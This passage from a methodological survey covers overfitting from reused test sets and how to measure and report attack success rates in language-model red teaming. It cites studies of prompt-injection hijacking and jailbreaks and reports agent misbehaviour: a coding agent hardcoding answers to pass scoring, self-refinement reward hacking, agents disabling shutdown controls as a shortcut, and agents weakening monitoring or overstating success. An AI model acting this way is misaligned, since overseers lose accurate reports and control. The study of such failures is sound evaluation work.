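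With 20 harnesses, 100 questions and d = 0.05, the margin is 18 points, compared with 14 for a single harness. It is wider than the expected inflation of 9 points because it has to hold for all 20 harnesses at once in 95 per cent of cases. The margin grows slowly with M, which is inside a logarithm, and it grows even less when the test is large. With 10,000 questions, going from one possible system to a million widens the margin only from 1.4 to 3.0 points.

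*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) traces this result to papers that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015 on drawing valid conclusions from reused data. Also in 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a scoring method for machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit to the same leaderboard. It updates an entrant's best score only when a new submission beats it, and it rounds the scores it releases.

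### The one-bit ladder

Bertran and colleagues reduce the feedback further, to a single bit per submission. Their version works as follows.

1. The tester fixes a maximum number of submissions, T, and a maximum number of improvements, K.
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. The software scores the model on hidden validation data and compares the score with the best so far.
4. If the new score is better, the software records it and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved". The first submission always counts as an improvement.
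5. The agent uses the replies and its training data to decide what to try next.
6. The search stops after T submissions or K improvements, whichever comes first.

The agent learns about the validation data only through the sequence of replies. If the tester fixed the agent's random choices, each possible sequence would lead to one model, and someone could in principle list all these models without seeing the validation data. M is therefore the number of possible sequences. At the jth improvement, the agent has learned only which submissions were improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other j − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 submissions, and M is the binomial coefficient C(T − 1, j − 1).

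With T = 50, there is one possible sequence at the first improvement and about 14 million at the seventh. If the 5 per cent error allowance is split equally over seven improvements, the margin for 5,000 validation examples grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 examples, the margin at the seventh would be 33 points.

One-bit feedback is therefore safe only when the validation set is large compared with the number of improvements. The program that learned 100 yes-or-no answers needed only one bit of feedback each time. It made about 50 improvements on 100 questions. The error bound for that search is about 59 points, so its 50-point error is within the bound.

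### Short prompts that reproduce a result

Bertran and colleagues then tested how much information from the validation data successful agents need. Their agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, trained machine-learning models on eight datasets. These covered census incomes, synthetic gene data, the sentiment of film reviews, two image-classification sets, image generation, language modelling, and human preference modelling.

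In the first experiment, some agents saw the full numerical score after each submission and others saw only the ladder's one bit, with three runs of each kind per dataset. On held-out data, the one-bit agents matched or slightly outperformed the others on all eight datasets. The agents seem to have relied mainly on changes large enough to show up as a yes or no. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, and every difference was within the margin the theory allowed.

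In the second experiment, one agent searched with full scores, and another condensed the first agent's strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens. A fresh agent then received only that prompt and the training data, without the validation data, the first agent's code or the record of the search. If the first agent's scores had depended on quirks of the validation data, the fresh agent should have failed to reproduce them. In 38 of 41 cases where the first agent had set a new best score, the fresh agent came within 5 per cent of it. The three failures were on the image-classification sets. For one language-modelling strategy, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8.

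The 5 per cent margin is generous for some datasets. On the census data, fresh agents with a blank prompt averaged 79.2 per cent and the best model from a ladder run reached 81.9, so a blank prompt would also have passed, as it would on the film reviews. The gene data are more convincing, because blank prompts averaged 61.8 per cent and the ladder run reached 74.9. Bertran and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantee for prompts is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token prompt gives a margin of about 20 points, so the evidence here comes more from the experiment than from the theorem.

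In the third experiment, Bertran and colleagues checked that the method can detect overfitting. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some datasets they also made the validation set smaller or added errors to its labels. The agents trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed to reproduce the results at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which would have been false alarms.

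These overfitted runs were easy to detect because the fresh agents had no validation data to train on and so could not overfit in the same way. The experiment provides little evidence about searches that overfit gradually through scores alone. Even so, the three experiments together are the best evidence that reusing a test set often does less harm than the worst case suggests. Agents that searched normally for hundreds of rounds showed no sign of overfitting on any of the eight datasets.

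The finding doesn't carry over to every evaluation. The validation sets here had at least 5,000 examples (or 5 million tokens of text), while many tests of language models have a few hundred questions or fewer. In principle, 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold about 530 bits, enough for the answers to 265 four-option questions, so a short prompt is reassuring only if the test is much larger than that. The agents also wrote recipes for training on separate data, whereas someone tuning a prompt or harness can put answers directly into the system being tested. The argument also fails if the model was trained on the test data, because that information doesn't have to pass through the prompt or the ladder.

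### Gaps between validation and test scores

Other research agents have done slightly worse after searching longer. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 past machine-learning competitions and ranked each result against the human entrants. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72.

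Hambardzumyan and colleagues then split the data once, hid the labels from the agents and used separate software for scoring. They used one tenth of the data to guide the search and another tenth, which the search never used, to make the final choice. The average rank rose to 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. These figures imply that the new procedure added 15.0 and 19.7 points, though the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

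The results suggest that noise, rather than memorised validation data, explains the earlier agents' results. If the agents had overfitted the data that guided the search, using the unused tenth to select the final models should have given clearly better ones. It made little difference which data was used, and test performance kept rising either way. The example of the 20 harnesses suggests why a fixed split helps. When each candidate has its own validation split, luck affects each score differently, and the search keeps the luckiest candidate. With a fixed split, more of that luck is common to all candidates. However, the new procedure changed several things at once, and it also prevented faulty scoring code from reporting perfect results, which had ruined some earlier searches.

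Choosing the final model by its test score would have added about 4 more points. This is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, and part of the gain is the winner's curse again, because the same test score is used both to choose the model and to measure it.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test improvement for six kinds of research agent on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs per agent on each task (324 runs). The agents saw only validation scores during 100 steps of search. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the task's metric, they improved test performance by 0.132 to 0.193 on average, depending on the agent. The average gap was 0.025 to 0.045, or 13 to 30 per cent of the test improvement.

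Most of the progress was therefore real, as Bertran and colleagues also found. But Zou and colleagues report only the size of the gap, not its direction, so their figure includes cases where the test result was better than the validation result, and ordinary noise would produce a gap even without overfitting. The gap still matters when comparing agents, because the first and third agents were only 0.015 apart in average test improvement. That is less than the typical gap for either one, so validation scores could easily have ranked them differently.

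### When the scorer becomes the target

More test questions reduce sampling luck, but they don't correct a judge's systematic mistakes. A search can still find outputs that the judge overrates, as happened when a single reference program judged test cases. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the evaluator as a component of the research system because a reported gain depends on how closely the score tracks true quality.

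*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the same model rated each draft and suggested changes, and human readers later rated the drafts with the same criteria. The model's ratings rose well above the human ones, and the human ratings fell in the last round. For grammar and punctuation, however, both sets of ratings continued to rise.

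The drift depended on what the judge had seen. When a copy of GPT-3.5 read one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. When the author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the original judge and the human readers was also no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and both models are now old, so the size of the drift is a poor guide to current systems. Even so, a judge that takes part in the revisions shouldn't also give the final score.

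### Memorised answers and disclosed held-out data

An agent can also exploit a fixed scoring program by memorising the answers it rewards. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a real task from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The agents had to write a program that identifies which verses appear in an imperfect speech transcript and divides the text between them. They could edit the program, score it and keep any improvement, for up to 30 experiments or one hour. Each agent had three runs. The score was a total error, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0.

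In the first study, the agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked with, and the error report showed the correct answers. Claude averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007. Both found the same general method, and Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude stopped. Codex continued, and much of its later gain came from special cases for individual recordings. Its final programs had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's had none. The instructions did not prohibit hardcoding like this.

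For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 recordings as a test, removed the correct answers from the error reports, told both agents about the held-out test, and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's final programs then contained no memorised verse numbers. In their conclusion, they attribute this to "one paragraph of disclosure", but they made all four changes together, so the study can't show that disclosure was the cause. Two of the changes made memorisation pointless or much harder, whatever the agents knew about the test.

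Codex had a lower held-out error than Claude on identifying and dividing verses, at 0.085 compared with 0.121, although the first study had led the researchers to expect that Codex's programs would transfer poorly. On the full score Codex did worse, with 0.251 against 0.121, entirely because one of its programs failed to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. The test had only two such recordings, so this one mistake added 0.5 to that run's score. It also explains most of the difference in overfitting. Codex's average gap between training and held-out scores was 0.231, compared with 0.052 for Claude, but would have been about 0.064 without the mistake.

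Some agents also found information that the researchers had not meant to share. One read the records of other runs through a shared version history, and others saved notes for future runs in their own long-term memory. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected runs from the second study and gave each new run a clean copy of the files. They recommend using clean copies by default, checking agents' memory features after each run, and reporting the parts of a score separately so that one rare error can't dominate the result.

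The loop still produced something useful. The best program had a held-out error of 0.079, about a tenth of the 0.760 for the hand-built software it replaced in the app. But two thirds of the older software's error came from wrongly accepting one of the two recordings that weren't recitations. On the rest of the task, the new program was about three times better. Askarbekuly and colleagues chose it from several programs by its held-out score, so 0.079 is probably a little too low.

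## Attack success rates when the attacker learns from each reply

A red team that tries 50 versions of a forbidden request and keeps the one that works is also selecting the best of many results. It does this deliberately, to find out whether any version works. Its score, the attack success rate, is the share of its goals that it reaches, such as getting the model to write a convincing phishing email. The usual rule for combining attempts counts a goal as reached if the judge accepts at least one reply.

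"Attack success rate" sounds like the share of individual attacks that work, and some developers use it that way. For a new model, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of attempts that drew a harmful reply and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, few attempts worked, but a persistent automated search could still draw a harmful reply in most scenarios.

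### From one attempt to many

Repeated attacks follow the same arithmetic as repeated attempts at a task. If k independent attempts on a prompt each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack success rate averages the chance of success over many prompts, and the average one-shot rate doesn't determine what it will be after repeated attempts. If each of 100 prompts has a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt, an attacker with 50 attempts at each will succeed on about 64 of them. If two of the prompts always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average one-shot rate is also 2 per cent, but the attack success rate stays at 2 per cent however many attempts the attacker makes. Any other set of per-prompt chances with the same average gives an expected rate between these two.

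Published results also fall in between. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that the agent reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks from 57 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar test of a later model, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column shows what the formula would give if every target had the same chance.

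| Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Many attempts, if all chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% (25 attempts) | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | nearly 100% |

The shortfall probably occurs because some targets are much harder to break than others. These models are no longer current, but anyone predicting a many-attempt rate from a small test faces the same problem.

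Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method for such predictions. It fits a curve to how p varies across prompts, which allows for small chances of success that 100 attempts would miss. A simpler approach is to estimate each prompt's p from 100 attempts and put it into the formula, but this treats a prompt with no successes as unbreakable. A prompt that works once in 500 tries has an 82 per cent chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, and an 86 per cent chance of at least one in 1,000. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, the simpler approach missed the rate at 1,000 attempts by 12.0 percentage points on average, and the new method missed it by 1.7.

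The ranking of attacks can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. Within 1,000 attempts, it achieved 93 per cent of the goals, while the other achieved 75 per cent.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that no attempt affects another. An attacker who reads each reply and changes the next request accordingly breaks both assumptions. Let hₜ be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. The chance of success within k attempts is then

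1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

Let h be the chance that an attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. If h starts at 2 per cent and rises by one point with each attempt, the attacker has a 49 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If h stays at 2 per cent, that chance is 18 per cent. But h can also fall, for example when an attacker runs out of ideas and keeps rewording the same request.

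*AgentRedBench* (2026) tests agents connected to business software. In a pilot against Claude Haiku 4.5, the attacker needed a second or third attempt in 15 scenarios. In 60 per cent of these, it changed its approach substantially to address the judge's feedback. In 27 per cent, it only reworded the attack, because the agent never used the tool that the attack relied on.

The main test in *AgentRedBench* allowed the attacker up to five attempts at each of 215 scenarios on each of eight models. Its figures imply that the first attempt succeeded in about 38 per cent of the 1,720 pairings of scenario and model, but the second succeeded in only about one in six of the remaining pairings. The first attempt had already removed the easiest pairings, so the drop doesn't mean that the attacker learned nothing.

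An attacker can also learn from one goal to the next. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. The attacker's median success rate rose from 4 per cent in early updates to 40 per cent in the last ones. A tester could not have calculated the second figure from the first, so measuring an adaptive attacker's success rate requires running that attacker. The tester still needs equal-budget resampling as a control, to show how often the attacker would have succeeded by repeating the original request.

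### A best-of-392 rate and a one-shot rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attacks are unsound because the rates estimate different quantities. They recommend starting from a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- the success criterion, which defines the replies that count as undesirable and which the judge only approximates;
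- the distribution of harmful goals, from which the test prompts are a sample;
- the conditions, including what the attacker knows, can change and can spend.

The rule for combining attempts completes the definition of the estimand, the quantity a test is meant to measure. Two attack success rates support a conclusion about safety only if their estimands are comparable and each test measures its own estimand accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the common mistake of comparing mismatched estimands to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

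Their main example is an attack published in 2023 by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which had a success rate of 89 per cent against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 per cent for an established attack. The new attack drew eight replies at each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 replies per prompt, and a scoring model selected one for the judge. The established attack got a single final reply per prompt. A prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 392 replies. The comparison therefore could not show which attack was better.

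Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 replies per prompt at every setting. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly above zero for others. In terms of the 100-prompt example, this is a shift from a few prompts always succeeding towards every prompt having a small chance of success. The smaller 7B model's one-shot rate also rose with temperature, so the settings themselves had some effect on that model.

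Chouldechova and colleagues then examined an evaluation by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 attacks about 50 attempts each but gave unaltered prompts only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that evaluation found a success rate of 0.31 for the unaltered prompts, 0.88 for the best attack, and less than 0.6 for most of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each unaltered prompt at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but a new attack clearly has to beat plain resampling before anyone can credit its design.

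The 0.83 is poor evidence that the model was dangerous. Some of the "harmful" prompts asked only for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break the provider's policy. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and an attacker who can't change the settings could not use it. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so none of these rates describes current systems. The argument about method doesn't depend on the rates, because the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for any model.

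*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The researchers sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None of three judges recorded a success with one reply per request, but with 100 replies they put the success rate at 100, 80 and 50 per cent. The highest figure came from a check that counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and the lowest from a language model that followed detailed criteria. An informal reading by hand gave about 42 per cent.

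### How judge errors grow with the search

With one attempt per goal, the effect of judge error is easy to calculate. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it accepts. Suppose two systems each have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On one system, it accepts 90 per cent of real successes and 30 per cent of failures, for a measured rate of 60 per cent. On the other, it accepts 76 per cent of real successes and 16 per cent of failures, for a measured rate of 46 per cent, so the judge alone accounts for the 14-point difference.

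Each attempt gives the judge another chance to record a success by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a hypothetical false positive rate of 1 per cent would record a false success on 39.5 per cent of goals within 50 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. The figure could be lower if the judge treats similar replies alike, or higher if an attacker who sees the judge's scores steers towards the kinds of reply it wrongly accepts.

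When real successes are rare, most replies the judge accepts will be failures. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the judge accepts every success and 1 per cent of failures, only about one accepted reply in eleven is a real success. A longer search finds more accepted replies but doesn't improve that proportion.

Real judges can do much worse than this on the replies that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models, and found that the judges did little better than chance. Another automated judge had already accepted all of these replies, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. The result therefore applies to the replies that decide a many-attempt score, not to ordinary output. Combining judges helped little, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

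In one comparison from the same paper, an attack with up to 10,000 attempts per goal ranked first by the judge's count but last after a correction for false positives. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of accepted replies that people confirmed as real successes. This may understate the success rate of an attack with several accepted replies per goal, since only one of them has to be real. The paper recommends collecting several accepted replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

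### Using a second judge and fresh samples

As with the essay revisions, the judge that guides a search should not also give the final score, because the attacker has kept whatever that judge scored highly, including what it scored highly by mistake. The two judges should also differ enough that they don't share many errors. Chouldechova and colleagues found that selection by a separate scoring model, rather than by the final judge, lowered the success rate only modestly. But the two models had the same kind of training on similar data, so they probably shared many errors.

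A record of what happened is better evidence than a judge's opinion of a reply. *GreyZone* (2026) tests automated red-teaming services on complete applications. It counts a payment attack as successful only if the transaction completes, and a theft of login details only if the secret appears in a reply the attacker can see. In one case, a service used diagnostic feedback from the application to refine its request but never obtained the secret. A judge that looked for cooperative replies might have counted this as a success.

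Adding a second judge can create a new error if the search stops at the first reply the original judge accepts. If the second judge correctly rejects that reply, the goal counts as a failure, even though the next attempt might have succeeded. The tester therefore needs to resume the search after a rejection or collect several candidate replies from the start.

The tester also has to rerun the winning prompt on fresh samples, because the winner's curse applies to attacks as well as harnesses. If 1,000 prompts each work 1 per cent of the time, about ten will succeed on their first try and look like effective attacks, but rerunning those ten will give a success rate of about 1 per cent. The new estimate should leave out the run that found the attack, and each rerun should start in a new conversation.

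Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, ran each of 384 attacks 50 times against an application built on GPT-4o, with no chat history. Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, while others worked much more often. A single trial could easily have put an attack in the wrong group. Even an attack that fails all 50 trials could still have a true success rate of about 6 per cent. GPT-4o also generated and judged the attacks, so any errors it made in judging would affect these rates.

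The success rate on reruns shows how reliably a prompt would work for the next person who copies it. A low rate doesn't cancel a real success, because an attacker who has extracted a genuine password still has it even if the same prompt would usually fail.

CAISI staff and red teamers from UK AISI developed attacks on a random subset of simulated office tasks, then scored them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest existing one. Luck on the development tasks can't explain the increase, because those tasks weren't used for scoring. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

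### When a many-attempt rate is the right one

Determined attackers search for an attack that works, so a safety decision often needs the success rate over many attempts. Feng and colleagues point out that attackers can automate thousands of parallel attempts, and they consider this rate a more faithful measure of risk than the one-shot rate. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. A company whose agent can read customers' bank details would learn little from a one-shot rate of 2 per cent if an attacker can try 50 times for almost nothing.

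Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, make a related argument about attacks with several versions. When they tested three versions of one attack on Mistral-7B, the best version broke 69 per cent of the prompts, but 88 per cent were broken by at least one of the three. For another attack with 36 settings, the settings broke 16 per cent of the prompts on average and the best broke 81 per cent, yet every prompt was broken by at least one setting. They recommend publishing the average, the best result and the share of prompts broken by at least one setting, because defenders need to know about every prompt that an attacker could break.

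Some of that extra coverage may come from repetition alone. Trying all 36 settings produces 36 replies to each prompt, while using only the best setting produces one. A fair control would draw 36 replies per prompt at the best setting. The combined figure still measures what an attacker could reach in 36 attempts, but it is weaker evidence that the settings expose different weaknesses.

The number of attempts also has to be realistic for the attacker in question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions, which would slow down a real attacker too. The attacker must then recognise the one success in 50, which is harder with instructions they can't test than with code they can run.

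Attack success also depends on the system around the model. VentureBeat reports that the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

### What to publish with the rate

Reports should give the number of attempts per goal alongside the success rate. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack had a 64 per cent success rate with up to 25 attempts, while another had a 32 per cent rate with a single attempt. When each had at most five attempts, the first attack's rate fell to 16 per cent and the second's rose to 66 per cent. The change also reduced the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts would let readers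 find the rate for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make.

Readers also need to know what feedback the attacker saw. An attacker who sees only the model's replies has less information than one who also sees tool error messages or the judge's score and comments.

The stopping rule can greatly change a per-attempt success rate. Suppose attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at another never do. With 50 attempts at each, half of all attempts succeed. If the tester stops working on a goal after its first success, one attempt in 51 succeeds, or about 2 per cent. The share of goals reached is 50 per cent either way. If testers decide to end the whole experiment after looking at the results, they should disclose that too. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports that its decision to stop training followed interim results as well as budget considerations.

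The tester should publish the judge's version, instructions and threshold for success, and say whether the judge also guided the search. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, since an overall accuracy figure can hide differences like the one that produced the false 14-point gap. A complete result might read: "The attacker reached 31 of 100 goals, with up to 50 attempts at each. It saw the model's replies but no scores. The search on each goal stopped once the first judge had accepted three replies. For every goal counted, two people who had not seen the search confirmed at least one of those replies."

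## What red teaming shows about safety before and after a fix

An attacker who reaches 31 of 100 goals has proved that the model can fail in at least 31 ways. That result is much less direct evidence for two other conclusions readers often draw from it, about how often the model fails in ordinary use and whether it is safe enough to release. The attacker kept the prompts that worked, and ordinary users may never write anything like them. Whether the model is safe enough also depends on the failures the attacker missed and on how much harm is tolerable.

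### Finding a failure and measuring a tendency

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to write prompts that make a target model behave in a given way. Against Llama-3.1 8B, the investigators succeeded on every goal in a subset of AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. They also had an 85 per cent success rate at eliciting hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. Because the investigators had learned to write prompts that cause hallucinations, this figure does not measure how often Llama hallucinates in ordinary conversations. One strategy they discovered was to ask the target to repeat a text, which shows that the model can produce the words but is no evidence that it tends to.

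A better search can raise such figures without any change to the model. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that measures how often and how severely a behaviour chosen by a researcher appears across automatically generated scenarios. *BLOOM-WILT* extends the tool, partly by letting the auditing model revise its strategy after seeing how earlier conversations scored. In tests for encouragement of self-harm by the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the extended tool raised the average presence of the behaviour from 51 to 100 per cent. It also overturned the earlier safety ranking of the tested models. The frequency measured across generated scenarios therefore depends on both the auditor and the model.

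In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) aimed to measure AI agents' tendency to take shortcuts. They gave agents built on ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to save a training run before a cost-control system shut it down, and the shortcut was to disable the shutdown controls. They varied conditions such as monitoring and stakes across eight versions of each task, and avoided prompts that nudged the agent towards the shortcut. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

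That figure is an average over the researchers' own mix of conditions. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, and only one version in eight blocked it. Shortcuts would probably be more common in a workplace where official procedures often fail. The rate also varied widely between models. Two Gemini models took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, compared with 2 per cent for the other eight.

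The result also depends on whether one counts tasks or agents. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) counted how often agents went beyond their assignment, for example by opening something outside the task folder. They did so in 18 per cent of tasks, but only 36 per cent of the 200 agents ever did. The figures imply about 18 tasks per agent, so if all agents had the same tendency, nearly every one would have done it at least once.

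Even a rate from real use applies only to the people and projects in the sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public dataset, agents severely weakened monitoring or review in 1.9 per cent of sessions and severely overstated their success in 1.8 per cent. In the lab's own sessions, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent.

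### How much a failed search is worth

A red team that finds nothing also produces evidence, but its value depends on how likely the team would have been to find something in an unsafe model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If n independent runs all find nothing, the evidence for safety is

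n × |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))| bits

Each bit doubles the odds that the model is safe. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign by adaptive attackers has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. Finding nothing is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, which gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The last column of the table shows how confident someone who started at 50 per cent should be afterwards that the model is safe.

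| Test that finds nothing | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adaptive campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 90% |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 bits | 56% |
| Five adaptive campaigns | 0.9 | 0.85 | 2.92 bits | 88% |
| Any number of campaigns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 50% |

A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee a useful test. If attackers succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, a failed attack is no evidence of whether the model is safe.

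The 520 prompts provide little evidence mainly because the harm is rare. Even if a safe model never failed, a clean result would provide only 0.75 bits. Fixed prompts work much better for common failures. If the unsafe model fails on 1 per cent of prompts and the safe one on 0.5 per cent, the same clean result provides 3.78 bits, more than the adaptive campaign did.

The formula assumes independent runs. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one run, and counting the messages as 100 runs would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A second run has to start over with a different operator or random seed and use no information from the first.

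The tester also needs values for q₁ and q₀, and Kaur's examples use illustrative ones. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the harmful capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe. Small samples make both values uncertain. If a campaign succeeds against nine of ten unsafe reference models, the 95 per cent interval for q₁ starts at about 0.55. At that value, with q₀ still at 0.1, a failed campaign would be worth about 1 bit instead of 3.17.

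For rare harms, the number of fixed prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the harm rate. Kaur says the most important open question for the analysis is how adaptive elicitation scales in this range, because a method that needed fewer independent trials would change what testers can establish. Adaptation may not help if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, because every result would then reflect that strategy and further results would add less than they seem to. Kaur acknowledges that this argument is not a proof.

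The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In another of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. With fixed prompts and a safe model that fails half as often as an unsafe one, the regulator needs 915 clean results if the unsafe model fails on 1 per cent of prompts, and 92,097 if it fails on 0.01 per cent.

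All this evidence covers only the kinds of prompt in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks against 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to those of real attackers, which the comparison did not include.

### From found failures to a rate in ordinary use

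To estimate how often a failure will occur in use, a tester has to know how often users write prompts of that kind. This is easier if the tester searches for categories of natural requests instead of single prompts. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories such as "The query is in Chinese" combined with "The query asks about family roles". One model generates many queries within a category, and another scores how badly the target's responses break a stated principle. A filter helps exclude queries that explicitly ask for bad behaviour.

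Once the search has found a category, the calculation is simple:

rate in use ≥ share of queries in the category × failure rate within it

If one query in 50,000 belongs to the category and the model fails on 30 per cent of those, it fails on at least 6 queries per million, or 60 a day at 10 million queries a day. The true rate may be higher because the model can fail on other categories too. Evaluators have to measure the category's failure rate on fresh queries, because the search selected the category for scoring badly, and they have to measure its share of queries on real traffic.

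Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, resampled responses to more than 1,300 patterns of prompts found by automated search in six open-weight models. Some behaviours appeared in 1 per cent of responses and others appeared consistently. These rates apply to someone who sends such a prompt, so estimating how often users in general would see the behaviour also requires knowing what share of them send one.

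When an investigator model writes the prompts, a similar bound works without named categories. Let p(x) be the chance that an ordinary user writes prompt x, π(x) the chance that the investigator does, and f(x) the chance that x triggers the behaviour. Then

log(rate in use) ≥ average of log f(x) − average of log(π(x)/p(x))

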